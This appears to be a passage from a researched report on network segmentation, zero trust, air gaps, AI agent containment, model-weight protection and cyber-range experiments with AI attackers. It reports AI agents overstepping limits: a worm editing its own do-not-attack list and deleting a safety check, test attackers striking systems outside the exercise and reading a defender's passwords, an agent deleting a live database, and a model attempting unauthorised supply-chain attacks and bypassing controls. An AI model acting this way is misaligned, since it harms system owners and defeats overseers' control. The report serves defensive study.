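None of these powers extends to a model on private hardware. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a thief might copy an unpublished one. In either case the developer cannot withdraw the copy, update it or see what it does. A cloud provider can still shut down a copy running on rented machines if it notices, but no provider can intervene when the copy runs on the attacker's own computers. Researchers have already tested an AI worm that runs on local hardware.

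Strict control of hosted models may push determined attackers to run private copies, so it should work best against accidents and casual misuse, and worst against a well-funded group that can run its own model.

Even when defenders cannot reach the attacking model, a cloud provider hosting its target can cancel stolen credentials, block the route of attack and fix the flaw for other customers. These measures work the same way whether the attacker is a person or a model, and wherever the model runs. A company with its own servers has to do this work itself, often after the attacker has moved on to another victim.

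### Average security and provider failure

Claims data and incident counts measure how often ordinary customers have trouble, but they are much less informative about the rare failures that take down all of a provider's customers at once, which posed the greatest danger in the model of 100 organisations on one platform. At-Bay's 100,000 policy years are a large sample of companies, but those companies rely on only a few cloud providers, and the claims cover only five years of each provider's history.

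AWS, Microsoft and Google have each sold cloud services for 15 years or more, and none has yet lost most of its customers' data or closed its whole platform for weeks. This is reassuring, but the record alone cannot establish that the risk is low. If each provider had an independent 5 per cent chance of such a disaster every year, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of seeing none in 45 provider-years (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). The true risk may be far lower than 5 per cent.

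Pang and Tanriverdi cite a study by Baskerville and colleagues in which integrating an organisation's systems reduced the number of entry points for attackers but increased the potential impact of a breach. A count of incidents would reflect the reduction in entry points but could easily miss the greater potential impact.

Smaller providers have failed more often, and the effect is visible in insurance records. At-Bay separates ransomware attacks on its customers from attacks on their suppliers or clients that cause the customers a loss. On a scale where all claims in 2021 equal 100, direct attacks rose from 16 in 2022 to 20 in 2023 and 24 in both 2024 and 2025. Indirect attacks rose from 2 in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and 16 in 2024, then fell back to 2 in 2025, so the first and last years alone would show almost no sign of this risk. At-Bay attributes the fall to the absence of a large shared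 event in 2025. In 2023 criminals had exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program that many companies used, and in 2024 they attacked CDK Global, whose software ran sales and repairs at thousands of North American car dealerships.

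## How segmentation, air gaps and compartments are built

Almost every isolated system still has to exchange something with the outside world, if only software updates. Isolation designs differ in how much they let through and how closely they check it. Stronger separation stops more attacks and accidents, but staff have to do more by hand.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial control systems. An operator who follows it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and allows traffic between them only through defined connections called conduits. A water company might put its office computers in one zone, its control room in another and its pumps in a third, with a conduit from the control room to the pumps but none from the offices. The operator sets a target security level for each zone, from level 1, which protects against accidents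 and casual misuse, to level 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

A firewall on each conduit would stop an infected office computer from contacting a pump. Inside a zone, machines can usually contact one another freely, so an intruder who takes over one pump controller can try the rest. An intruder in the control room can also operate the pumps, because the conduit between them is there to carry the control room's commands.

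CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, covers computers that run physical equipment. It advises operators to design each zone so that its critical functions depend as little as possible on outside networks. A pump zone that needs a cloud sign-in service before anyone can open a valve would not meet this goal. The guide also recommends separating the systems that control a process from the safety systems that shut it down, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other. Finer rules might let a monitoring program read a pump's speed but not change it.

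Zones are hard to change once a plant is running. Much industrial equipment runs continuously for decades, and CISA wants engineers to review each change for its effects on safety, operations and maintenance, and to make a full backup before and after. Many older devices cannot run modern security software, so they depend heavily on the barrier around their zone.

### Counting the connections

Suppose an organisation has 200 computers on a flat network, where each can open a connection to any of the other 199. Counting each direction separately, that makes 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible connections. If administrators divide the network into ten zones of 20 computers, each zone has 20 × 19 = 380 possible connections, or 3,800 across all ten. Permitting 15 connections between particular computers in different zones brings the total to 3,815, less than a tenth of the original number.

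The reduction in connections depends on how the 15 rules are written. A rule that lets every computer in one zone contact every computer in another permits 20 × 20 = 400 connections. Fifteen such rules permit 6,000, which raises the total to 9,800, about a quarter of the original number.

A shared credential can undo the division into zones even when the firewall rules are strict. Suppose ten of the 15 permitted connections link the zones in a ring, and administrators use these links to sign in remotely. Suppose also that one administrator's password works on all 200 computers. An intruder with that password can sign in to a computer in the next zone, move to any other computer there, and continue round the ring. All 39,800 pairs are then reachable again, although the firewalls still permit only 3,815 direct connections. If each zone had its own password, an intruder with one of them could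 sign in to only the 20 computers in that zone.

An account that can rewrite the firewall rules can have the same effect in one step. On a cloud platform, the control plane manages the virtual firewalls, so one administrator's account may be able to rewrite the rules for every zone a customer owns.

### Default-deny microsegmentation

Administrators who use microsegmentation can adopt a default-deny policy, blocking every connection except those the work requires. If each of the 200 computers needs to contact five others, 1,000 connections remain, or 2.5 per cent of the flat network's total. A compromised web server could still connect to the database behind it, but not to the payroll system.

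CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) recommends moving one application or group of systems at a time. Administrators find out what it depends on, write the rules, and first run them in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything. Each report shows either a suspicious connection or a legitimate one that the administrators missed. One agency in the guide refined its rules this way before enforcing them, and asked a pilot group of users to check that each system still worked.

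A trial period can miss rarely used connections. A 30-day trial has about a one-in-three chance of catching a job that runs once a quarter. Connections to standby equipment may carry traffic only in an emergency, so a new rule could block recovery from an outage, and nobody would notice until the outage happened. Administrators need to test those connections deliberately.

Small zones also need constant upkeep, because new applications and servers change the list of necessary connections. CISA accepts that larger zones are easier to manage, but advises organisations that choose them to consider extra protection and monitoring.

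Administrators can enforce the rules in network equipment, in software on each machine, or with the cloud provider's own tools. The provider's tools integrate closely with the applications they protect, but they may work only on that provider's platform, which may make it harder for a customer to leave. They also make the barriers between a customer's zones depend on the provider's control plane. An attacker who exploited the Entra ID flaw of 2025 could have gained the administrator powers needed to change those barriers.

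### Zero trust

An ordinary firewall allows or blocks a request mainly based on where it comes from. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, compares this approach to an airport, where passengers pass through one security checkpoint and can then walk freely around the boarding area. Zero trust instead checks requests as close as possible to each protected resource.

When someone asks to open a file, an enforcement point holds the request and sends it to a policy engine. The policy engine decides whether to allow it based on the person's identity, the condition of their device, the time and place, and the rules for that file. The enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. For example, an employee might get in from a known work laptop during office hours but not from an unknown device abroad at midnight. The system can repeat the check during the session.

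A stolen password gives an intruder less access under this design, because permission to use one system does not grant access to another. The intruder can still do whatever the account is normally used for. In NIST's example, someone with a human resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to open the employee database.

Zero trust can limit how far a break-in spreads, but it can also widen an outage because it adds a new shared component, the policy engine. If an attacker or a hosting provider's mistake makes the engine unreachable, the organisation's systems may be unable to connect to each other. NIST suggests running it in a well-secured cloud or keeping copies in several places. Copies help only if they do not all fail together, as they did in June 2025 when a single bad policy crashed Google's Service Control in every region.

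Most organisations have to combine several products to build such a system. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a voluntary guide with example systems.

### Separate identity systems

Many organisations keep all their accounts in one directory. If a company's offices and its power plant share that directory, an intruder who steals administrators' credentials from the office network may be able to use them in the plant. CISA therefore advises against any direct trust between office and plant identity systems. A plant that uses the same directory software as the offices should have an entirely separate installation.

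Remote staff and suppliers can then enter the plant's network through a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only entrance. It can require a second proof of identity, record each session and limit a supplier's access to an agreed maintenance period. These checks are especially useful for older equipment that has no password protection of its own.

With separate systems, many employees need two accounts, and administrators must cancel access in two places when someone leaves. A strict system could also lock out an operator during an emergency. CISA considers emergency access essential and suggests short-lived, closely monitored "break-glass" accounts. A cloud customer could use similar accounts when the provider's sign-in service is down, if the accounts do not depend on that service.

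### Egress control, guards and data diodes

Egress control can stop an intruder's program from contacting the intruder, as it did for some SolarWinds victims, or from sending out stolen files. It suits a building-control server that needs two outside destinations much better than an office laptop that visits hundreds of websites. Because most traffic is encrypted, a firewall may be unable to tell what data is being sent to an approved destination, but it can still record the destination and limit the volume.

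A guard, usually placed between networks with different levels of secrecy, also inspects the content of each message and passes on only those that match an approved format. It might let ships' positions through if each message contains only a number, a time and a pair of coordinates, and reject anything with free text. It could not check whether the coordinates were correct. Every new type of message needs new rules, and ordinary documents may need a human reviewer, so guards work best for short, standard messages.

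A common data diode design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A power station could send sensor readings through a diode to an AI model in the cloud that predicts equipment faults. Neither the model nor an intruder in the cloud could send a command back through the diode, so a bad prediction could do harm only if staff acted on it.

A secret network could protect its secrets by using a diode in the opposite direction, which would let it receive reports without releasing anything. A harmful file could still come in with the reports. In both cases the sender gets no reply, so it cannot confirm that the data arrived, and engineers on the sending side cannot use the diode to repair anything remotely.

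### Air gaps and air-gapped clouds

People still carry data across an air gap on removable drives. CISA treats these drives as a significant route of attack and recommends encrypting the data, checking its digital signatures, restricting who may use the drives and recording each use. It also warns buyers against equipment whose security depends entirely on an air gap, because someone may later connect the network to another.

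Carrying data to isolated computers by hand takes time. If a technician needs 20 minutes to update each of 200 computers, one round of updates takes about 67 hours. NIST considers it disproportionate in most cases to deny a system all network access and make people use a directly connected terminal, since this could prevent them from doing their jobs.

An air-gapped cloud is a whole set of data centres with no network connection to the provider's public cloud. Customers inside it can create virtual machines, store files and use hosted AI models as usual. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer such services to governments. An outage in the public cloud's control plane should not spread to an air-gapped cloud, and a signing key stolen from the public service should not work there if the two use different keys.

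Customers in an air-gapped cloud still share a control plane, so one fault could stop them all. The provider may also use much of the same software in its public cloud, in which case an update can bring a flaw into the air-gapped one. Updates often reach the air-gapped cloud later, which gives engineers time to find faults in the public version but also delays security fixes.

A smaller platform gains less from sharing resources. An isolated cloud with a quarter of the workloads would need about twice as much spare capacity relative to its size, according to the square-root calculation for independent workloads. Its staff may also need security clearances, in which case the provider cannot call on all its engineers in an emergency.

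### How cloud providers divide their own services

Within a region, AWS divides some services into cells, which are separate copies that each serve some of the customers. Engineers also call this a bulkhead design, after the walls that stop a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest.

A service has to direct each customer to the right cell. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that if this mapping is complex, it only moves the risk to that service. Cells that have to communicate also lose some of the benefit of isolation, because a failure in one can affect another.

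Shuffle sharding gives customers overlapping groups of servers instead of fixed ones. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* illustrates it with eight servers. If all eight serve everyone, a request that crashes one server may move to the next and crash that too, until every customer loses service. If engineers divide the servers into four fixed pairs, the same request disables one pair and a quarter of the customers. With shuffle sharding, each customer gets one of the possible pairs drawn from all eight:

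(8 × 7) / 2 = 28

If one customer's requests crash both of its servers, only customers with the same pair, about 1 in 28, lose service completely. Customers with another 12 of the 28 pairs still have one working server, but their software must retry failed requests. The remaining 15 pairs include neither failed server.

AWS developed the method for Route 53, its domain name service, because attackers often try to overwhelm such services with traffic. Buying enough filtering equipment to protect every customer would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. This gives about 730 billion combinations, enough to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. According to AWS, an attack on one domain therefore has no noticeable effect on the others.

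Shuffle sharding protects customers from faults that begin with one customer's requests, but it cannot help when every server receives the same bad data. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a program deleted the addresses for a central database from the directory, so even working name servers would have returned an empty entry. With a hosted AI model, shuffle sharding could stop one customer's requests from crashing the model for everyone, but a mistake in the model itself would be present on every server.

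### Isolating an AI agent

An agent that manages computers has to read error logs, support tickets and other text that outsiders may have written. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) argues that training and filters make it less likely but cannot rule it out, and therefore proposes barriers that should hold even if an attacker controls everything the agent chooses to do. Such barriers would also limit an agent that made a mistake or pursued an aim nobody gave it, because they restrict actions regardless of the reasons for them.

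The design is for Kubernetes, widely used software that runs applications across many machines. Programs the agent writes run in a sandbox, a closed environment that lasts only for the session, holds no credentials and usually has no outside network access. Ordinary containers, which package programs to run separately on one machine, share the core of its operating system, so a single flaw in that core could let a program escape. Podala Narasimha recommends sandboxes that add a layer between the program and the core, either by imitating the core or by giving each sandbox a small virtual machine. The extra layer can slow some programs down, and as of late 2026 AWS customers had to install and maintain the sandbox software themselves.

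The agent holds no passwords for the systems it manages outside the sandbox. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks the request and passes it to a separate program that has the necessary credentials. When the agent works on someone's behalf, it can do only what both it and that person have permission to do. The gateway also checks the details of a request, so an agent might be allowed to change how many copies of an application are running but not to reduce the number to zero. The Kubernetes control software checks the same rule again in case the gateway is misconfigured.

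Podala Narasimha gives the agent less freedom as the stakes rise. In a live system, it can read information and propose changes by itself, but a person has to accept each proposal. Direct changes also need approval, which covers only the exact action shown to the approver and then expires. The system refuses all deletions. At PocketOS, a rule of this kind could have stopped the agent from deleting the live database and its backups if it had also covered Railway's storage and staff had not left a usable credential in a file.

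Operators can also stop an agent at the gateway. If an outage kept them from revoking the agent's cloud permissions, a gateway they controlled could still refuse its requests, unless the gateway relied on the same identity service.

This design has no test results yet. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, traces four imagined attacks through the barriers but reports no measurements of how often they would succeed or how much the barriers would slow an agent's work. The checks are also less independent than they look if one administrator writes the rules for all of them, because that person could make the same mistake in each.

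AI may also help run the barriers. NIST noted in 2020 that software agents were beginning to manage network security, but that there was no settled way for them to prove their identity. An agent might need only a simple key, while a human administrator would need a second proof of identity. An attacker could mislead such an agent into granting access the attacker was not authorized to have.

### Why permitted connections are the hard part

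An agent in a sandbox with no connections can do little useful work. An agent that maintains a company's software, for example, might need to download components, read error reports, edit the code and consult a hosted model. Even if the sandbox permits only those four connections, the access the agent needs for its job also gives it much of what it would need to damage the code or release private data.

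Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb, popularised by Willison, that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful tools, and a way to send information out or change other systems. Removing any one of these from a session greatly limits the damage.

Some jobs need all three connections, such as a customer-service agent that reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and sends replies. Blocking any of these would end the service. The company could instead let the agent see only the writer's own order and reply only to that person. A stranger's message could still produce a wrong or rude answer, but it should not expose another customer's address. This protection comes from compartmentalising the data, since every network connection stays open.

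Another approach is to divide the agent into two parts. One part reads the untrusted text but has no powerful tools. The other plans the work and sees only the first part's summary, so instructions hidden in the text are less likely to control it directly. But the summary may still be false, and the planner could still make a harmful decision that the rules allow.

Human approval can catch some of these decisions, but it takes time. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. Checking only the riskiest 5 per cent would take 40 minutes, but the other 380 requests would go through with no check beyond the rules. People who approve long lists of routine requests may also stop reading them carefully.

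Podala Narasimha acknowledges that rules can't be used to judge whether a permitted action is wise. Restarting a server may be right at one time but disastrous during a backup. The connection to a hosted model has a further weakness, because the agent has to send the model whatever information it is working on. Running the model inside the isolated network would close that connection, but the organisation would need suitable equipment and someone to maintain the model.

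### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model beyond the developer's control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, according to the strongest attackers that each level should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
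|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

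RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Storing the weights at more sites protects against outages but makes theft more likely. If each of ten sites has an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 per cent, and one theft is enough to lose control of the model. An outage would have to hit all ten sites to make the model unavailable everywhere. A developer could limit the problem by keeping a few spare copies encrypted and offline.

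For stronger protection, RAND proposed physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Weights are unusually suited to such limits because the files are large. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but would take nearly three years under a limit of one gigabyte a day. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 to protect its model weights.

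The difficulty is again that some traffic has to leave. A model that writes 10 billion words a day for its customers sends out about 60 gigabytes of text daily. A single daily limit high enough to allow this would also let a terabyte out in 17 days. The developer can set a much lower limit for each customer and internal connection, but an attacker who controlled many connections could still combine their allowances. RAND therefore also recommended developing hardware that would let a model answer requests while keeping its weights out of reach of the computers that handle the answers.

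## Controlled experiments with AI attackers on test networks

A cyber range is a closed test network built to imitate a real one, with servers, staff computers and firewalls. Researchers can release an AI attacker inside the range, count the machines it takes over, and repeat the test under different conditions. Several groups published such experiments in 2026.

### An AI worm on a flat network

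A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, but it relied on a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, and it could not use that flaw on patched machines.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an AI model to find a way into each machine, rather than relying on a fixed list of flaws. The model studies the machine, proposes an attack, tries it, and changes the plan if it fails. They used an unmodified 2025 model that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it tries to install a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to machines that have the model.

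The test network was flat and had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Guan and colleagues gave each machine at least one realistic weakness and installed nothing that would detect or block an attack. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting the worm from a single attacking machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 (70 per cent), and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). Guan and colleagues also state that it took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it identified, not all 33.

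The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines grew at a roughly constant rate at first, whereas a worm with a constant reproduction number above 1 would speed up. This may be because all 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which limited each run to about ten simultaneous requests to the model, however many copies of the worm existed. A real worm that captured more GPUs might accelerate, while one that started with a single GPU might spread more slowly than in the test. The main runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model, because they relied on the shared GPUs. In a separate test, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

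Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The others usually failed because the model had chosen a sensible approach but written faulty code. After a failure, the worm tried again, often from a different machine. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. A barrier that merely makes each attempt less likely to succeed may therefore only delay such a worm, unless someone notices the failures.

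Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners of real machines might have only days to patch a newly published flaw before a worm like this could exploit it.

These results do not predict how far the worm would spread in a real company, where many machines would have no weakness it could find and some would have security software. The worm also did not hide its activity and left regular traces that a monitoring system could look for. Outsiders could not yet repeat the test because the paper was still under peer review and Guan and colleagues had withheld the worm's code to prevent misuse.

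An accident in one run suggests how much passwords matter. The researchers mistakenly packaged the worm with a file containing the test network's administrator passwords, and the worm found them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had missed, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. They left this run out of the main results. A company cleaning up after a worm could face the same problem if it overlooked one machine and did not change its passwords.

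Guan and colleagues recommend microsegmentation and zero trust but tested neither, and they describe their flat network as the worst case. There is reason to expect barriers to help, since the worm could enter some machines only with passwords it had found on others, and copies on machines without a GPU needed a route back to a model. But an infected machine could send its queries back through the machine that had infected it, so a connection that let the worm into a zone might also let it keep working there.

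### How the researchers contained the worm

Guan and colleagues expected the worm to gain full control of the virtual machines and disable any safeguard inside them, so they put the essential barriers in the host system, which the worm could not reach. The host blocked outgoing traffic unless the test needed it. When the worm tried to download software, a local server supplied stored copies, so that the worm appeared to have Internet access. Other rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from contacting the Internet. The worm could not start until another program confirmed that it was inside the test network. A monitoring program checked the barriers and restored any that failed.

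The worm interfered with the safeguards it could reach. Its code included a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times it removed an address from the list before targeting that machine. When a start-up check failed on some machines because it did not recognise their operating systems, the worm deleted the check so that its copies could run. Neither change let the worm escape the test network, because the network barriers were in the host.

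The barriers held in all 15 runs, which is encouraging evidence for this type of isolation. Large cloud providers use similar technology to separate their customers. But the test was not especially demanding, because the worm was not instructed to escape and its model was much weaker than the best available. A later review found a small gap that would have let an infected machine send one-way messages to a few services on the host, though the gap did not allow an ordinary connection. Guan and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for future tests.

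### Enterprise and military ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used two more elaborate networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies training exercises to governments and armed forces. The enterprise range has about 20 machines in seven network segments and imitates a technology company. The military range has about 15 machines in six segments and imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own firewalls and directory of accounts.

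The attacker was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first let it attack each range without opposition. They then added a defending agent, which had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network and the administrators' passwords. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a customer's own equipment.

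| Range | Defender | Time | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The attacker took control of the enterprise range without exploiting any software flaws. It used unchanged factory passwords, passwords that had been reused, and the company's own administrative tools. The military range took longer, partly because the attacker had to break into two separate organisations. The decisive step was working out an administrator's password that opened six machines the attacker had been unable to enter. The separation between those machines had delayed the attacker, but the shared password removed much of that benefit.

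The 48 hours is an inexact measure of the military range's strength, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used those sessions to compare versions of the agent, and in one ten-hour session the agent mainly re-established access it already had. The four-hour figure for the enterprise range comes from the better of two attempts. In the other, which lasted about five hours, several workstations crashed and the agent took over only six machines.

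The defenders' success on the military range also looks greater than it was, because the attacker had much more time when there was no defender. It took 16 machines in 48 hours without a defender and none in under seven hours with one. The fairer comparison is with an undefended session of just over four hours, in which the attacker took three machines.

The two defenders achieved this result in different ways. Opus 4.6 removed malicious software already on the network and added firewall rules. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out within another 16. The smaller model put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit its success mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-in attempts, both in place before the test.

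On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 changed the passwords in the main directory but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker entered that system, found a new administrator's password in its logs, and used it to take over the directory. The smaller model changed none of these passwords and locked itself out of its own computer after four hours.

### Tests that blocked almost everything

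The closest thing to a direct test of isolation is a simpler network in the same study, with ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 markers that the researchers had placed on the machines. It got into all the web servers and employees' computers but never found the route to the databases, which were in a separate part of the network. This suggests that a boundary between parts of a network can protect the machines behind it, at least during a one-hour test.

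Putting a defender on one machine made little difference, and the attacker still captured 18 to 21 markers. The ten web servers all had the same flaw, so protecting one left nine other ways in. When defenders could work on every machine, the attacker captured nothing. The defenders had tightened sign-in rules, removed unnecessary privileges and set every machine's firewall to block traffic by default.

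But these firewall settings also made every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored the result as a complete success because they counted only captured markers. In a real company, customers and staff would have lost the service, so the test provides little evidence about segmentation that leaves necessary connections open. The defenders also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the protection came from the firewalls.

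When the AI attackers could not reach their assigned targets, they sometimes turned to systems outside the exercise. They attacked the defender's machine and the software that ran the test network until the researchers added instructions forbidding this. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrators' passwords, because both agents worked from the same computer. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

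### Twenty runs against AI defenders

Many of the same researchers used the enterprise and military ranges again in June. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told an Opus 4.6 agent to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still tell such groups apart by their methods. Each imitated group attacked each range twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini defending, which made 20 runs. In each run, the defender had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

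Balassone and colleagues counted all ten enterprise runs as compromised and all ten military runs as defended or stalemates. On the enterprise range, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when the smaller model was. In one run it took control of the whole directory in 84 minutes, and the defender never detected it. On the military range, it took over no machines in nine runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended.

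In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the central tool administrators used to manage and investigate the company's machines. The tool still had a factory password and could run commands with full privileges on every machine it managed. The network had seven segments, but the tool was allowed to work across them. Commands sent through it also looked like ordinary administration. SolarWinds' Orion had given human intruders a similar advantage. A company that divides its network but leaves one such tool poorly protected may gain much less protection than one would expect from the number of segments.

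The difference between the two ranges is less clear than it appears because the study's definition of compromise was not applied consistently. In one enterprise run, the attacker took two firewalls but got no further because the defender had changed the directory's passwords. Under the study's definition, a compromise requires control of the directory or at least three machines. This run met neither condition but still counted as compromised, while the military run in which the attacker also took two machines counted as defended.

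### Other explanations for the difference

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the networks. They call the enterprise range flat and the military range segmented, and at one point say that layout alone determined the outcome. Chance is a poor explanation, because if their classification is right and the choice of range made no difference, the probability that all ten successful attacks would fall on the enterprise range is 1 in 184,756.

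That calculation shows that something about the two ranges mattered, but not what. The 20 runs used only two networks, and repeating a test on the same pair does not separate the effects of their many differences. The enterprise range had seven segments, one more than the military range. It had factory passwords on firewalls and monitoring tools, and its directory stored passwords in a form that an intruder could recover. The military range had stronger passwords, limits on sign-in attempts and two separate directories.

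Passwords clearly affected the enterprise results, and the network's layout alone is unlikely to explain them. The zones were the same in all ten runs, yet the attacker took over anywhere from 2 to 12 machines. Balassone and colleagues say that changing the factory passwords on security tools was the most effective defensive action in the study. On the military range, most attacks stalled at the outer edge, so they seldom tested the barriers further inside.

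Two military runs give more direct support for segmentation, because in each the attacker got past an early obstacle before a barrier stopped it. In one, the attacker found working credentials for a mail service, but a firewall kept it from using them to go further. In the other, it found an exposed gateway through which it could detect about 40 machines, but it could not take over any of them across the network's internal divisions. Segmentation probably contributed to the military results, but the experiment cannot show how much.

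The length of the runs may also have contributed. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of useful approaches and were repeating earlier scans. But the same model had previously taken over the whole military range when it had about 48 hours and no opponent. The new runs show that the range, with a defender present, could withstand this attacker for about six hours. That is useful if staff can respond within six hours, but much less so if they may take longer, such as over a holiday weekend.

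Most of the lead authors on both studies work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and sells it to defenders. *Synthetic APTs* declares no competing interests. It uses its result on network layout to argue that good network design can make up for a smaller model like the one the company sells, so the emphasis on layout doesn't necessarily work against the company's interests. An AI model wrote the first report on each run from the raw logs, and a person then checked it. An independent group should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

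### Results from newer models

Other experiments suggest that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, a system by Singer and colleagues that helps a model plan and carry out attacks across several machines. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after its developers redesigned it around the usual stages of an attack. Results for a model with simple tools may therefore underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do with the same model. Incalmo moves from machine to machine but does not copy itself, and it uses large commercial models, so a model's host could cut off its access.

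The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a test range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first leading model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Tech Jacks article is weaker evidence because it is a brief news item that describes the results as reported.

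Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably, and on AISI's hardest short tasks GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview, with an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent against 68.6. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 per cent on the same tasks. The Alias Robotics experiments used the older Opus 4.6, so a current model might do considerably better on the military range than it did.

Small improvements at each step add up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps has the same independent chance of success, a model needs to succeed about 95 per cent of the time at each step to complete 20 per cent of its attempts, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to complete 60 per cent. For the stronger model, ten extra steps of the same difficulty would lower the completion rate only from 60 to about 51 per cent, while one barrier that it passes 20 per cent of the time would lower it to 12 per cent.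 Adding many weak barriers may therefore help less than adding one that is hard to get through.

Network barriers also do little against a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier or product they trust, as the SolarWinds compromise did. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

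According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software. Against a real attack of this sort, separating the accounts that write software from those that publish it might help more than dividing each customer's network into more zones.

Socket, a company that sells protection against such attacks, also describes a separate simulation in which Astra drew fewer serious warnings than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra drew 34 across 54,218 tasks, and Sol drew 73. But Astra was more likely to search for credentials, and in some of the flagged cases it used a credential to read private messages or bypassed a control on a live system. Compartmentalisation addresses such actions more directly than a network barrier does.

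AISI's supply-chain test involved no real targets, unlike the live-Internet runs that AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. According to the report, AISI disables some safety filters when it tests models, so the public version of Astra may behave differently from the version AISI tested.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only the zones while keeping the machines, weaknesses, passwords and attacker the same. The worm study is a good starting point for such an experiment, because Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network publicly and to let approved researchers request the worm's code.

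Passwords had such a large effect in the other experiments that researchers should vary them separately. That gives four conditions:

| | Passwords shared between machines | Separate passwords for each group of machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat network** | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| **Network divided into zones** | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

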